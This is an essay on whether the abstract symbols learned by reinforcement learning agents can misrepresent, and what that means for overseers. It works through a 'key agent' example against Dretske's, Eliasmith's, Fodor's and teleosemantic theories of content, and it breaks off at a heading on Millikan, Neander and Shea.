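# Can a Learning Agent's Abstract Symbols Misrepresent, and Does It Matter for Oversight?

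## What a learned symbol is, and what it would be for one to misrepresent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Researchers use it to train agents to play video games and control robots. Most of these agents turn pixels into actions through a large neural network whose inner workings are very hard to follow. Some have an intermediate stage that is meant to be easier to read. It consists of a small set of discrete internal states, called symbols, that stand for objects, properties or relations. The agent chooses its actions based on these symbols. Someone who oversees the agent can look at them to find out what it has detected and, perhaps, what it is trying to reach.

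An overseer can rely on an agent's symbols only if they mean what the overseer thinks they mean. If a symbol labelled "key" turns on when no key is there, the agent may have made a mistake, or the symbol may never have meant "key" and the label is wrong. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to tell such cases apart in animals and people, and machine learning researchers now face the same problem in systems they built.

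### Reinforcement learning in brief

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s* and the agent takes an action *a*. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) returns a number. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, Σ γᵗ*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

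A reward is just a number. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing until someone interprets it, for instance as part of a preference for some ways of behaving over others. Two scales of value can assign quite different numbers to the same situation and still rank every option identically. So an agent that learns from pixels and rewards gets no words from either, and if one of its symbols is about keys, something else has to make it so.

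### Three ways for an agent to get symbols

One way to learn symbols is from images alone. An object-centric encoder compresses an image into a few vectors, or "slots", ideally one for each object, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one, and it needs no labels for objects such as balls or paddles. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) built an agent this way in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They trained the encoder on scenes collected by a policy that acted at random, then froze it while the agent learned its task, so reward had no influence on what the slots encoded.

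A slot is a list of continuous numbers, so turning it into a discrete symbol takes a further step. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, did this for three Atari games. For each region of the screen, their encoder produced a presence value, a position and an encoding of appearance. They counted a region as holding an object if its presence value passed a threshold. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the appearance encodings into as many clusters as the game had types of object, numbered class 1, class 2 and so on. They named the clusters only after forming them, using a small set of objects whose identity they knew from the game itself. Each cluster's name was based on the labelled objects nearest its centre.

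The results varied by game. In Skiing, many trees ended up in the class named "player". Other encoders lose objects. In the robotics paper *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026), small objects such as cubes often merged into the robot or the background because they covered few image patches. A small cube adds little to the reconstruction error, even when the task is to pick it up.

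A concept bottleneck instead uses a vocabulary chosen in advance. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes a concept predictor *g* that turns the state into a list of yes-or-no answers, *g*(*s*) = [*c*₁(*s*), …, *c*ₖ(*s*)], to questions such as whether a paddle's location is above zero. The policy then turns that list into an action. Since the policy receives only those *k* bits, it must treat states with the same bits alike, and it loses reward if those states call for different actions. Raman and colleagues show that the best policy using the concepts falls short of the best policy overall by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest gap in the long-run value of any action between two states with the same bits. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this limit is 200ε, which is loose unless ε is tiny. The limit doesn't depend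 on the concepts' names, and swapping the labels on two concepts wouldn't change the agent's performance.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a longer chain, in which the agent identifies objects and their properties from pixels, then computes relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, and a decision tree uses those relations to choose an action. In their experiments, the object descriptions came from a tool with access to the true contents of the game, so the names were guaranteed to be right. Grandien and colleagues replaced that tool with their learned encoder. With a neural network choosing the actions, the average score fell from 19.0 to 16.8 out of a possible 21 in Pong, and from 93 to 65 out of 100 in Boxing.

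The third route starts from the agent's skills. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, assume an agent that already has a set of skills, each with an initiation set, the low-level states from which the skill can run. Their opening example is a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. The robot may operate on a small grid, on a huge one, or in a real room with cameras and motors. If it has skills for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key and using it, it can plan in all three settings with four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

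Konidaris and colleagues define a symbol as the name of a test τ on low-level states, together with the set *Z* of all states that pass the test. Suppose an agent starts somewhere in *Z* and plans to use skill 1 and then skill 2. The plan is certain to be executable if and only if skill 1's initiation set contains all of *Z* and skill 2's initiation set contains every state in which skill 1 could leave the agent. The same check extends to plans of any length. Konidaris and colleagues prove that an agent can evaluate every plan if it has a symbol for each skill's initiation set and a way to compute where each skill leads, and that it needs both. In practice, the agent learns the tests from experience. The resulting symbols have names like "symbol29", and people work out afterwards what they seem to be about.

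In a treasure-hunting video game, one of these learned tests was for whether the agent could climb down the topmost ladder. All the agent's examples from near the top of the screen came from the one open cell there, where the skill worked, and all the counterexamples were lower down. The test therefore accepted almost any position that was high enough, including positions inside solid concrete. Konidaris and colleagues regard this over-generalization as harmless, since the agent can never be inside the concrete.

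Whether the symbol was wrong depends on what it means. If it means "the ladder skill can run from here", which is how the planner uses it, then it was wrong. If its meaning is just the set of states that pass its test, then it means something like "high up" and is never wrong.

### A symbol and its content

To state that difference, we need to distinguish a physical state from what it is about, since the word "symbol" is often used for both. Philosophers call the physical state the vehicle and what it is about its content. The vehicle might be a unit's activation, a cluster number, or a bit in memory. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the distinction with an adding machine. All that happens inside the machine is that two physical states cause a third. We can read the first two states as the numbers 2 and 3 and the third as 5, but this reading is a mapping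 added to the causal process. Content has what Egan calls a "satisfaction condition", the condition under which the state represents accurately.

The vehicles cause everything an agent does. The policy responds to a bit being 1, whatever the 1 represents. We appeal to content when we want to call the 1 correct or incorrect.

Machine learning researchers often use the word "representation" without such a standard in mind. Landau and Keren (2026) note in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that engineers usually mean an internal encoding that a model can use, and they think this usage serves engineers well. Philosophers generally also require that a representation be able to get things wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which analyzes whether the internal states of large pre-trained models have meaning, treats this as part of what it is to be a representation. Martínez's (2025)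 encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation* likewise lists room for misrepresentation among the widely agreed constraints on any theory of the subject. His example is a person who believes that a white wall is red.

### The key agent

Suppose an agent walks to any object that turns on one of its symbols, S. In training, it meets 500 red keys, which each bring a reward, and 500 grey stones, which bring none. S turns on for 490 of the keys and for 10 stones caught in glare. Since 98% of the objects that turn S on are keys, the overseers reasonably label S "key".

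After training, the agent moves to a place with two new kinds of object. Red stones switch S on, and grey keys do not. The agent walks to the stones and leaves the keys where they are.

| Object | S | If S means "key" | If S means "red object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 red keys (training) | on | correct | correct |
| 10 red keys (training) | off | wrong | wrong |
| 10 grey stones in glare (training) | on | wrong | wrong |
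| 490 grey stones (training) | off | correct | correct |
| Red stones (deployment) | on | wrong | correct |
| Grey keys (deployment) | off | wrong | correct |

All the keys among the thousand training objects were red and all the stones were grey, so S makes the same 20 errors whether it means "key" or "red object". Accuracy on those objects therefore can't show which reading is correct, and more training on the same kinds of object would not help. The readings differ on the new objects in deployment, the red stones and grey keys. S is wrong about both kinds if it means "key", but if it means "red object", it is right about them every time and the overseers gave it the wrong name.

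S might also mean "reddish light is reaching the camera", in which case applying S to the stones in glare was not an error either. Martínez describes a similar case, where a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb produce the same internal state. If a state means whatever causes it, this one means "red wall, or white wall under a red bulb", and it can never be false. This is the disjunction problem, the main obstacle for theories that derive content from correlation.

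### Four ways for a reading to fail

**Misrepresentation** is an error by the symbol's own standard: the symbol is on when what it means is absent, or off when what it means is present. If S means "key", it misrepresents whenever a red stone turns it on. The harm depends on where the errors fall as well as on how many there are. Raman and colleagues prove that if concept predictors are at all imperfect, their errors can fall so that the two states an agent most needs to tell apart get identical bits. Even at 98% accuracy, the errors can do harm if they fall on the cases that matter.

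**Label mismatch** is a difference between a symbol's content and the name that people gave it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car with a built-in rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The car learns only from whether it was right to stop, so its symbol "red_light" can come to fire for pedestrians as well as for red lights, and the car will still stop whenever it should. But if the rule changes so that in an emergency the car may ignore red lights when nobody is on the road, it may drive on when a pedestrian is there, because it treats the pedestrian as a red light. This can happen even if the symbol is reliable about its actual content, "pedestrian or red light".

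**Indeterminacy** means that there is no fact about which of several contents a symbol has. Egan's example is the state in a frog's brain that triggers a tongue strike. Philosophers have variously taken it to mean "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing", and she doubts that facts about the frog alone can settle the matter. She adds that without a definite condition for being accurate, nothing supports the claim that a particular activation is inaccurate. Some errors can still be identified, however, when the indeterminacy is limited. If it were unsettled whether S means "key" or "red object", S would still have been wrong about the grey stones in glare, because they are neither keys nor red objects. There would be no answer only for the red stones and the grey keys, because each fits one of the two contents but not the other.

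**Misuse** is a fault in the policy. Every symbol is correct, but the policy relies on the wrong one. For example, the Pong agents of Delfosse and colleagues moved their paddle based on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The key agent would be a case of misuse if it had a second symbol that accurately picked out keys by their shape, but its policy didn't use that symbol.

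It is seldom clear which of these categories a real result belongs to. In Skiing, for example, Grandien and colleagues scored their classes against the game's own list of objects, so each tree in the "player" class counted as an error. The error rate is the same whether the trees were also misclassified by the cluster's own standard, if it has one, or the cluster was a group of similar-looking shapes, some of them trees, that someone named after its most important member.

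### What overseers do with symbols

An overseer can use an agent's symbols in several ways. The simplest is to watch which symbols are on and treat them as a running account of what the agent has detected. When the agent acts badly, the overseer can look for the symbol responsible. Raman and colleagues count this among the main attractions of concept-based agents, along with the chance to correct a mistaken concept by hand while the agent is running. Delfosse and colleagues let experts prune whole concepts that the policy ought not to use, or write extra rewards in terms of concepts. An overseer can also try to prove general statements about the agent, such as that the car always stops for pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues point out that such a proof is about the symbol "pedestrian", so it covers actual pedestrians only if the symbol represents them.

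All of this requires that the symbols drive behaviour, which researchers can test directly. *Prism* (2026), a study of agents that play the board game Go, took 500 positions, replaced the active concept in each with five alternatives in turn, and found that the agent's move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. Disabling a single concept that was active in about 15% of positions reduced the agent's win rate against a standard Go program from 100% to 51.8%. For most of the other concepts, the drop was under 5%.

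Overseers also have to know what the symbols are about, which is harder to test. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) describes teams of agents in a combat game whose learned concepts start out as unnamed numbers. The researchers assigned meanings afterwards by finding which features of the game each concept was most closely tied to. They matched one agent's Concept 2 to a particular enemy unit and tracked it through an episode. Its activation fell as the enemy moved away, rose when the enemy was near again, and dropped sharply at step 64, when the enemy died. This is decent evidence that the concept has something to do with this enemy, and it fits the reading "enemy unit 1 is close" quite well. But it also fits "there is a live enemy nearby" and "there is a target worth attacking here", and a single episode with one tracked enemy cannot separate these readings. Seeing how the concept responds when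 a different enemy approaches would help distinguish the first reading from the other two.

Which reading is correct affects what an overseer should do next. Suppose the key agent walks up to a red stone. If S means "key" and has misfired, the fault is in perception, and the overseers should improve the detector. If S means "red object", the detector is working correctly, and the overseers should instead correct the label and give the policy a symbol for keys, which it has never had.

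## Content as information, and why correlation leaves no room for error

Smoke carries information about fire, and the rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age, whether or not anyone interprets them. In the 1970s and 1980s, several philosophers tried to base an account of thought on such relations. The approach suits learned symbols because an overseer can record when a symbol is on and what is in front of the agent, then calculate how strongly the two correlate.

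### Dretske's requirement of certainty

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarized the best-known theory of this type, from his 1981 book. In this theory, a signal S, such as a symbol, carries the information that something is F if P(F | S) = 1 and the probability of F would be lower without S. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes that certain.

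Dretske had several reasons for not accepting a threshold below 1, such as 0.9. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that an object is red and 0.91 probable that it is a key, but less than 0.9 probable that it is a red key. The signal would then carry the information "red" and "key" but not "red key". Information could also be lost in copying. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable, which is below the threshold even though each link meets it. Any threshold below 1 would also be arbitrary, and it would separate information from knowledge. With a threshold of 0.9, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones would have the information that it is red without knowing that it is.

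In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, Suppes thought the requirement was a mistake, though not one that ruined the general plan. Dretske answered the natural worry that nothing is ever that certain by pointing out that we always hold some circumstances fixed when we read an instrument. For example, a voltmeter's spring could weaken, but we ignore this when we read the needle. He called such circumstances channel conditions and admitted that choosing them is partly pragmatic.

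In the key agent's training, P(key | S) was 0.98, short of the required 1. If we count good lighting as a channel condition, we exclude the ten stones in glare and the probability rises to 1. But P(red object | S) also rises to 1, since all the keys were red.

Dretske could separate these two because he required the connection to be lawful, not just regular. A thermometer carries no information about the room next door, even if that room happens to be equally warm, because its reading doesn't depend on the temperature there. He also discussed a child who learns to recognize water. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so he asked why the child hasn't learned to recognize oxygen instead. His answer was to test the child with things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust. The red stones and grey keys test S in the same way. S responds to the stones and not to the keys, so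 it depends on colour, and the information it carries in good light is "red object". The theory therefore implies that the label "key" is wrong.

It is much harder to show that S itself is wrong. On Dretske's definition, nothing can carry the information that an object is red unless the object is red, so false information is impossible. If S's content were just the information it carries, S could never misrepresent. To allow for false beliefs, Dretske therefore tied content to the information a structure has the job of carrying. Blue ink on a map has the job of carrying information about water, so it means water even where a careless mapmaker has put it on dry land. Similarly, teaching a child about birds produces an internal structure with the job of carrying the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later activates that structure, the child has misrepresented the aeroplane.

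This relies on a sharp line between learning, when the correlation must be perfect, and later use, when mistakes become possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports two objections by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The first is that there is no principled point at which learning ends. The second concerns a pupil who has learned to recognize dogs and, just after training, takes a fox for a dog. The fox would have had the same effect just before training ended, so we could equally say that the pupil learned "dog or fox" and made no mistake. The teacher's having only dogs in mind doesn't help, because the theory is supposed to explain content without relying on what somebody else means. The key agent faces the same objection, since a red stone on the last day of training would have turned S on. S also made 20 errors during training, when the theory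 requires none.

### Choosing the best correlation

Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that if we insist on perfect correlation during learning, symbols have definite contents, but we have to pretend that learners never make mistakes. Weaker correlations allow for mistakes, but each symbol then correlates to some degree with many things. For example, a state that makes a bird peck may correlate with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks.

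One response is to pick the strongest correlation. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, proposes that a neural state refers to the set of causes with which it has the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions". He suggests mutual information as a natural measure of dependence, meaning the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another.

S was on for 500 of the 1,000 training objects, so before we know anything about an object, our uncertainty about S is one bit. If we know whether the object is a key, we can predict S with a 2% error rate. The remaining uncertainty is −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98, or about 0.14 bits. The mutual information between S and "key" is therefore 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits, and it is exactly the same for "red object".

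Other candidate contents share more information with S. If the ten stones that turned S on were the only ones in glare, then under the content "red object, or stone in glare" S makes only ten errors, the keys it missed, and the shared information rises to 0.93 bits. Under the content "whatever turns S on", S makes no errors and the shared information is the full bit. The table also shows the results if the agent then meets 100 red stones, all of which turn S on, and 100 grey keys, none of which do.

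| Candidate content of S | Errors in training | Bits shared in training | Errors with the 200 new objects included | Bits shared with the 200 new objects included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 20 | 0.86 | 220 | 0.31 |
| Red object | 20 | 0.86 | 20 | 0.88 |
| Red object, or stone in glare | 10 | 0.93 | 10 | 0.94 |
| Whatever turns S on | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

With the new objects included, "red object" shares far more information with S than "key" does. But "whatever turns S on" still shares the most. No content can share more than one bit with S here, and this one is guaranteed to share all of it, so a rule that maximizes information will always assign S a content under which S is never wrong.

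This is the disjunction problem in numerical form. In the classic example, someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. The viewer's "horse" symbol is on, and it correlates better with "horse, or cow at night" than with "horse". If the better correlation determines its meaning, the symbol is correct, because the animal outside is a cow at night.

### Restricting the candidates

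Defenders of informational theories can try to exclude contents like "cow at night". Eliasmith does so by requiring the statistical dependence between a symbol and its content to hold across all stimulus conditions, such as different distances and lighting. A content that specifies a condition can't be tested across all conditions, so it isn't eligible. Cows in general are eligible, but across all conditions their dependence is strongest with the viewer's "cow" symbol, not the "horse" one.

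This works quite well for the stones in glare. "Stone in glare" is not eligible, and stones in general turned S on only 2% of the time in training, so S was wrong about those ten. It doesn't help with the red stones, which turn S on in any ordinary light. Eliasmith accepts this kind of result. He says that if he couldn't tell dogs from cats and called them all dogs, he would be making a mistake by other people's standards but not by his own. By the same reasoning, an agent whose only relevant symbol is S makes no mistake of its own about red stones.

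The restriction also needs a source. Eliasmith would take the definition of a stimulus condition from the sciences that use the term, or a list of genuine kinds of object from fields such as biology. That is a reasonable way to do neuroscience, but it means the correlations fix the content only after someone has decided which contents are candidates.

Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, compares probabilities instead. For him, S represents a class F if members of F are more likely to turn S on than members of any other class G, so P(S | F) > P(S | G), and if F is more probable given S than given any other symbol T, so P(F | S) > P(F | T). The philosopher Robert Rupert uses only the first condition and applies it only to natural kinds.

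Comparing rates lets a rare cause beat a common one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Rupert's theory with a symbol that one kind of thing activates four times out of six and another kind three times out of three. The symbol means the second kind, although the first has activated it more often. This has a bizarre effect for the key agent. Red stones turn S on 100 times out of 100 and red keys 490 times out of 500, so if "red stone" is an eligible class, S means "red stone" and misrepresented red keys all 490 times they turned it on.

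Artiga and Sebastián raise a similar problem with a real animal in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. The dronefly is harmless but looks like a honeybee, so predators avoid it. Suppose that a bee and a dronefly each have a 60% chance of activating a predator's warning state, and that six out of ten of these insects are droneflies. Droneflies then cause 60% of the warnings. If the bees evolve to look slightly less like bees, droneflies will also activate the state at a higher rate than bees do, and by Usher's test the state will no longer represent bees. But if the state means "dronefly", it is hard to see why the predator avoids a harmless meal. Artiga and Sebastián also object that if content depends on how common things are, killing some bees could change what an animal's state means.

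Eliasmith points out that a bird's "cat" symbol can be about cats even if its false alarms far outnumber its correct activations, as long as a cat is more likely to activate it than something else is. The difficulty arises when the wrong thing activates a symbol as reliably as the right thing does, as red stones do for S.

Light is another candidate for the content of S. S is computed from an image, so the image always shares at least as much information with S as any object in front of the camera does. Artiga and Sebastián argue that informational theories therefore tend to assign contents too close to the senses, such as "face-looking thing" instead of "face". Eliasmith replies that we also hear, smell and touch dogs, and that the simplest way to name the common source of all these signals is "dog". That is a fair reply for people, but the key agent has only a camera, so "reddish light"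 is a simple description of what S depends on.

For S, the measures above either remove the error or depend on a list of candidates that does not come from the correlations. Some philosophers still think that information is enough. Usher argues in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that statistical relations can account for misrepresentation without appealing to function. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, offers a newer informational theory meant to solve both the misrepresentation and disjunction problems.

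### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor, whose 1984 paper made the disjunction problem famous, proposed that a symbol means the cause on which its other causes depend. This solution doesn't require comparing the strength of correlations. Cows seen at night cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, so if horses stopped causing them, cows would stop too. The reverse does not hold, because a person who never mistook a cow for a horse could still recognize horses.

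The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory as three conditions. A symbol means F if:

1. it is a law that Fs cause the symbol;
2. anything else that causes the symbol does so only because Fs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of history.

To apply this to the key agent, we ask what would happen if we broke one of the links. If we painted every key grey, keys would no longer turn S on, but red stones still would, so the stones' effect does not depend on the keys'. If we instead made the agent's vision insensitive to red, keys and red stones would both lose their effect. Keys turn S on because they are red, so "red object" is a better candidate than "key" for what S represents. On this reading, S represents the red stones correctly.

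The same reasoning undermines "red object". If we lit red objects with a green lamp, they would stop turning S on, but reddish light from another source still would. The more basic law connects S with reddish light. The encyclopedia describes this problem for a person whose "dog" symbol depends on a single visual pattern, but notes that this assumption is unrealistic because people recognize dogs by many sights and sounds. That creates a different problem, since each of these routes can work without the others and there may be no basic law at all. For an agent with one camera and one colour to detect, the single-pattern assumption is close to the truth.

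In one sense, red stones do turn S on only because keys did. If the agent had not earned rewards for red keys during training, S might never have become sensitive to red. But this is dependence over time, which the third condition excludes. Fodor had good reason to exclude it. After conditioning, a bell makes a dog salivate only because food already did, but salivation does not mean "food".

Other causes of S don't depend on keys, red objects or light. An engineer can turn S on by writing a 1 into the agent's memory, even with the camera unplugged. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made this objection about electrodes in a brain. If an electrode can trigger almost any brain state directly, the second condition is almost never met. It is hard to justify excluding such interventions as irrelevant to meaning without already assuming what the symbol means.

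A deeper objection is that the theory doesn't explain why foxes can cause a certain brain state only because dogs can. The natural answer is that the state means "dog" and foxes resemble dogs, but this uses the meaning to explain the dependence, when Fodor needed the dependence to explain the meaning. He could reply that he was giving only a sufficient condition for content, so a symbol that fails it isn't a counterexample. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* objects to this way of arguing, and its more fundamental critique is that we can't consider only hypothetical cases that satisfy Fodor's conditions.

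### Does interpretability inherit the problem?

Interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of neural networks do and represent. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a written dialogue by Wentworth and Petersen, argues that this research faces the same problem as the philosophers. In one example, a neuron fires for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and of an impersonator. The correlations fit "Halle Berry, or a Halle Berry impersonator" as well as they fit "Halle Berry", so they don't support our intuition that the neuron has mistaken the impersonator for her.

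Their main example is an image network with an internal pattern for horses. A picture of a cow at night activates the pattern by mistake, and the network then processes the picture as if it showed a horse. A researcher looking for a pattern that is active if and only if there is a horse would not find one. The real horse pattern would look polysemantic to the researcher, meaning that it stands for several different things, when it actually stands only for horses and is sometimes wrong.

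The argument assumes that interpretability methods are mostly based on correlation. This was true of several studies in the previous section, in which researchers named a cluster or concept after whatever it matched best. In the work on Go, however, researchers replaced active concepts and watched the moves change. Such interventions show what a symbol does, but not necessarily what it is about. For example, switching S on would presumably make the key agent walk to the nearest object whether S means "key" or "red object".

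Landau and Keren find the same reliance on correlation in research on whether different AI models come to represent the world in the same way. That research compares which inputs each model treats as similar. They argue that a perfect match on this measure would not settle what either model represents, or which of its activations are errors. They also describe a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of possible accidental correlations grows as models get larger. Much of the reported similarity between models disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this. A larger network therefore gives a researcher more chances to find a unit that matches "horse" by luck, which is a different problem from finding a horse unit that makes mistakes.

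Contrary to another of Wentworth and Petersen's assumptions, correlation can sometimes provide good evidence about whether a response is an error or a second meaning. We would expect a unit that stands for both horses and cows to respond to cows in daylight, so if it responds to cows only in the dark, error is a more plausible explanation. But no amount of such testing can rule out that the unit means "horse, or cow at night", because that meaning predicts exactly the same activations as "horse" with errors at night. Most researchers would dismiss it as contrived, and probably rightly, but they would be relying on a view about which meanings are reasonable, since the data fit both. Artiga and Sebastián show that the difficulty remains when two candidates are equally natural. A theory that allows a state to have two meanings whenever two things activate it about equally often cannot distinguish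 a predator whose state means "bee or dronefly" from one that keeps mistaking droneflies for bees.

The most doubtful assumption is that the network's pattern has a single meaning of its own. The example supposes that the network takes the cow for a horse, and Petersen is unsure how far this carries over to real systems. When a classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, we call it an error because we wanted it to find cats. A language model that writes that the earth is flat may be predicting the next words very well, in which case it has made no error by its own standard. A network might also recognize horses through many units that each respond to an odd mixture of things, with only the combination specific to horses. Those units really would be polysemantic, and looking for the one true meaning of each would be a mistake.

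So the argument shows only that if a unit has one meaning and sometimes misfires, we can't tell from its correlations alone which activations are the misfires. Identifying them requires some other standard. One reader of the dialogue suggested checking whether an activation leads to false predictions. Wentworth and Petersen discuss whether the standard could come from what training optimized the unit to do, though Wentworth says he isn't convinced this is the right approach.

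## Content from function: what training selects a symbol for

Philosophers who doubt that correlation leaves room for error have turned to functions for a standard of correctness. A heart that has stopped beating has failed because its function is still to pump blood. A pebble doesn't pump blood either, but this isn't a failure because pumping blood isn't its function. Likewise, if a symbol's function is to indicate keys, it misrepresents when a stone activates it, even if stones do so every day.

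A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is historical. Pumping blood helped early animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist now, and the noise contributed nothing. On this view, an item's selected function is the effect for which evolution, or some similar process, kept items of its type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because natural selection favoured earlier pineal glands for doing so. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because functions can lapse. The forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors were for flying, but its flippers are not.

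A rival view leaves out history and defines a part's function as whatever it contributes to whichever activity of the whole system we want to analyse. An engineer could study a neural network this way without knowing how it was trained. But if a function is just what a part tends to do, a part that loses the tendency also loses the function, so it can't malfunction. The key agent's symbol S reliably sends the agent towards red stones, and on this view that would count as one of S's contributions.

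Teleosemantic theories derive a symbol's content from the function it was selected for. Under these theories, a symbol can be wrong while every part of the agent works normally, as when glare turns S on for a grey stone. A symbol also doesn't have to be right most of the time. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, since a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator, but their alarm state still means that a predator is present.

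### How reward could give a symbol a job

Dretske had already said, in his earlier work on information, that a belief's content is the information it has the job of carrying. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he gave an account of how learning could assign the job. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets it out as three conditions and illustrates them with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

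1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a particular state.
2. The system learns to produce some behaviour when it is in that state. The bird pecks at things while exploring, the pellets taste good, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking.
3. The system learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would not have paid off.

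Once all three hold, the bird uses the state as an indicator of red pellets. According to Dretske, the state's function is now to indicate red pellets, so it represents them and can misrepresent something else as a red pellet.

The third condition relies on a distinction between triggering causes and structuring causes. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring. The structuring cause is the electrician's earlier work, which explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light. When the bird sees a pellet, its visual state triggers a peck. The structuring cause is the history of rewarded pecks that connected this state to pecking. Dretske wanted the meaning of a state to help explain behaviour. The visual state's correlation with red pellets explains why it causes pecking, even though its physical properties are enough to trigger each peck and its meaning seems to add nothing to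 the triggering.

We can follow the same steps in the key agent with a very simple learning rule. Suppose the agent stores two estimates of the reward for walking to an object, *V*(on) for when S is on and *V*(off) for when it is off. Both start at 0.5. In training the agent tries every object, receives a reward *R* of 1 for a key and 0 for a stone, and moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the result:

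*V* ← *V* + 0.1(*R* − *V*)

This is a one-step case of the rule Butlin describes for Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method. The full rule also adds the discounted value of the best next action, which gives earlier actions credit for the rewards they made possible. Here each trial ends at the object, so that term is zero.

The first red key that turns S on raises *V*(on) from 0.5 to 0.55. A stone in glare lowers it, for example from 0.9 to 0.81. S was on for 490 keys and 10 stones, so *V*(on) ends up fluctuating around 0.98. S was off for 10 keys and 490 stones, so *V*(off) fluctuates around 0.02. After training, the agent walks only to objects with an estimate above 0.5, which are the ones that turn S on.

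S turning on is the triggering cause of each walk, and the thousand updates are the structuring cause. S controls where the agent goes because it correlated with keys. If S had been on equally often for keys and stones, both estimates would have stayed near 0.5 and S would have had no control over where the agent went.

This answers part of the disjunction problem. "Red object, or stone in glare" shares more information with S than "key" does, so a theory based on correlation alone favours it. But each stone in glare weakened the connection between S and walking, so these stones are not part of what S is for, and S misrepresented all ten. Fodor's objection about the pupil who takes a fox for a dog also loses much of its force, because the 1988 account counts only the things that actually helped to establish the state's role, and no fox did. Similarly, a red stone on the key agent's last day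 of training would have turned S on, but it would have brought no reward and lowered *V*(on). The account doesn't settle whether S is for indicating keys or red objects, since every rewarded object was both.

This example does not quite fit Dretske's own definitions. He continued to require certainty for indication, and S fell short of it. Butlin's version requires only a correlation, which seems enough, because the learning rule works the same way at 98% as at 100%.

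The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could connect an internal state to a behaviour just as well as learning could. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discussed, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so something inside it must correlate with the season. Dretske didn't want to say that thought governs the behaviour of either. His learning requirement excludes both, but Butlin admits that wanting to exclude them isn't enough to justify it. The requirement is easier to defend if it concerns only the contents that explain an individual's behaviour, which is how Dretske came to use it.

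Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because an artificial thing could not also be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's 1988 book mentions learning in neural networks. Butlin thinks even AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the three conditions. Training adjusted its weights using the correct label for each image. Some pattern of activity came to correlate with images of pandas, and training preserved the weights that made this pattern produce the answer "panda". Butlin counts this against Dretske's theory of agency, because a classifier pursues no goals. As a theory of content, though, it gives a sensible result, because it allows AlexNet's panda pattern to be wrong when another animal activates it.

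Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that the learning step presupposes a system that already has the right causal organization. This is true of the key agent, whose engineers gave it a camera, a unit that could become S and an adjustable link to movement. But we can describe these parts without saying that any of them means anything. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have representations of a fairly demanding kind, and Dretske can explain how S got its function without fully answering that question.

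### Millikan, Neander and Shea

Dretske's account concerns the link between a symbol and behaviour. Other teleosemantic theories apply to representation more widely and differ over which part of a system's history determines a representation's content.

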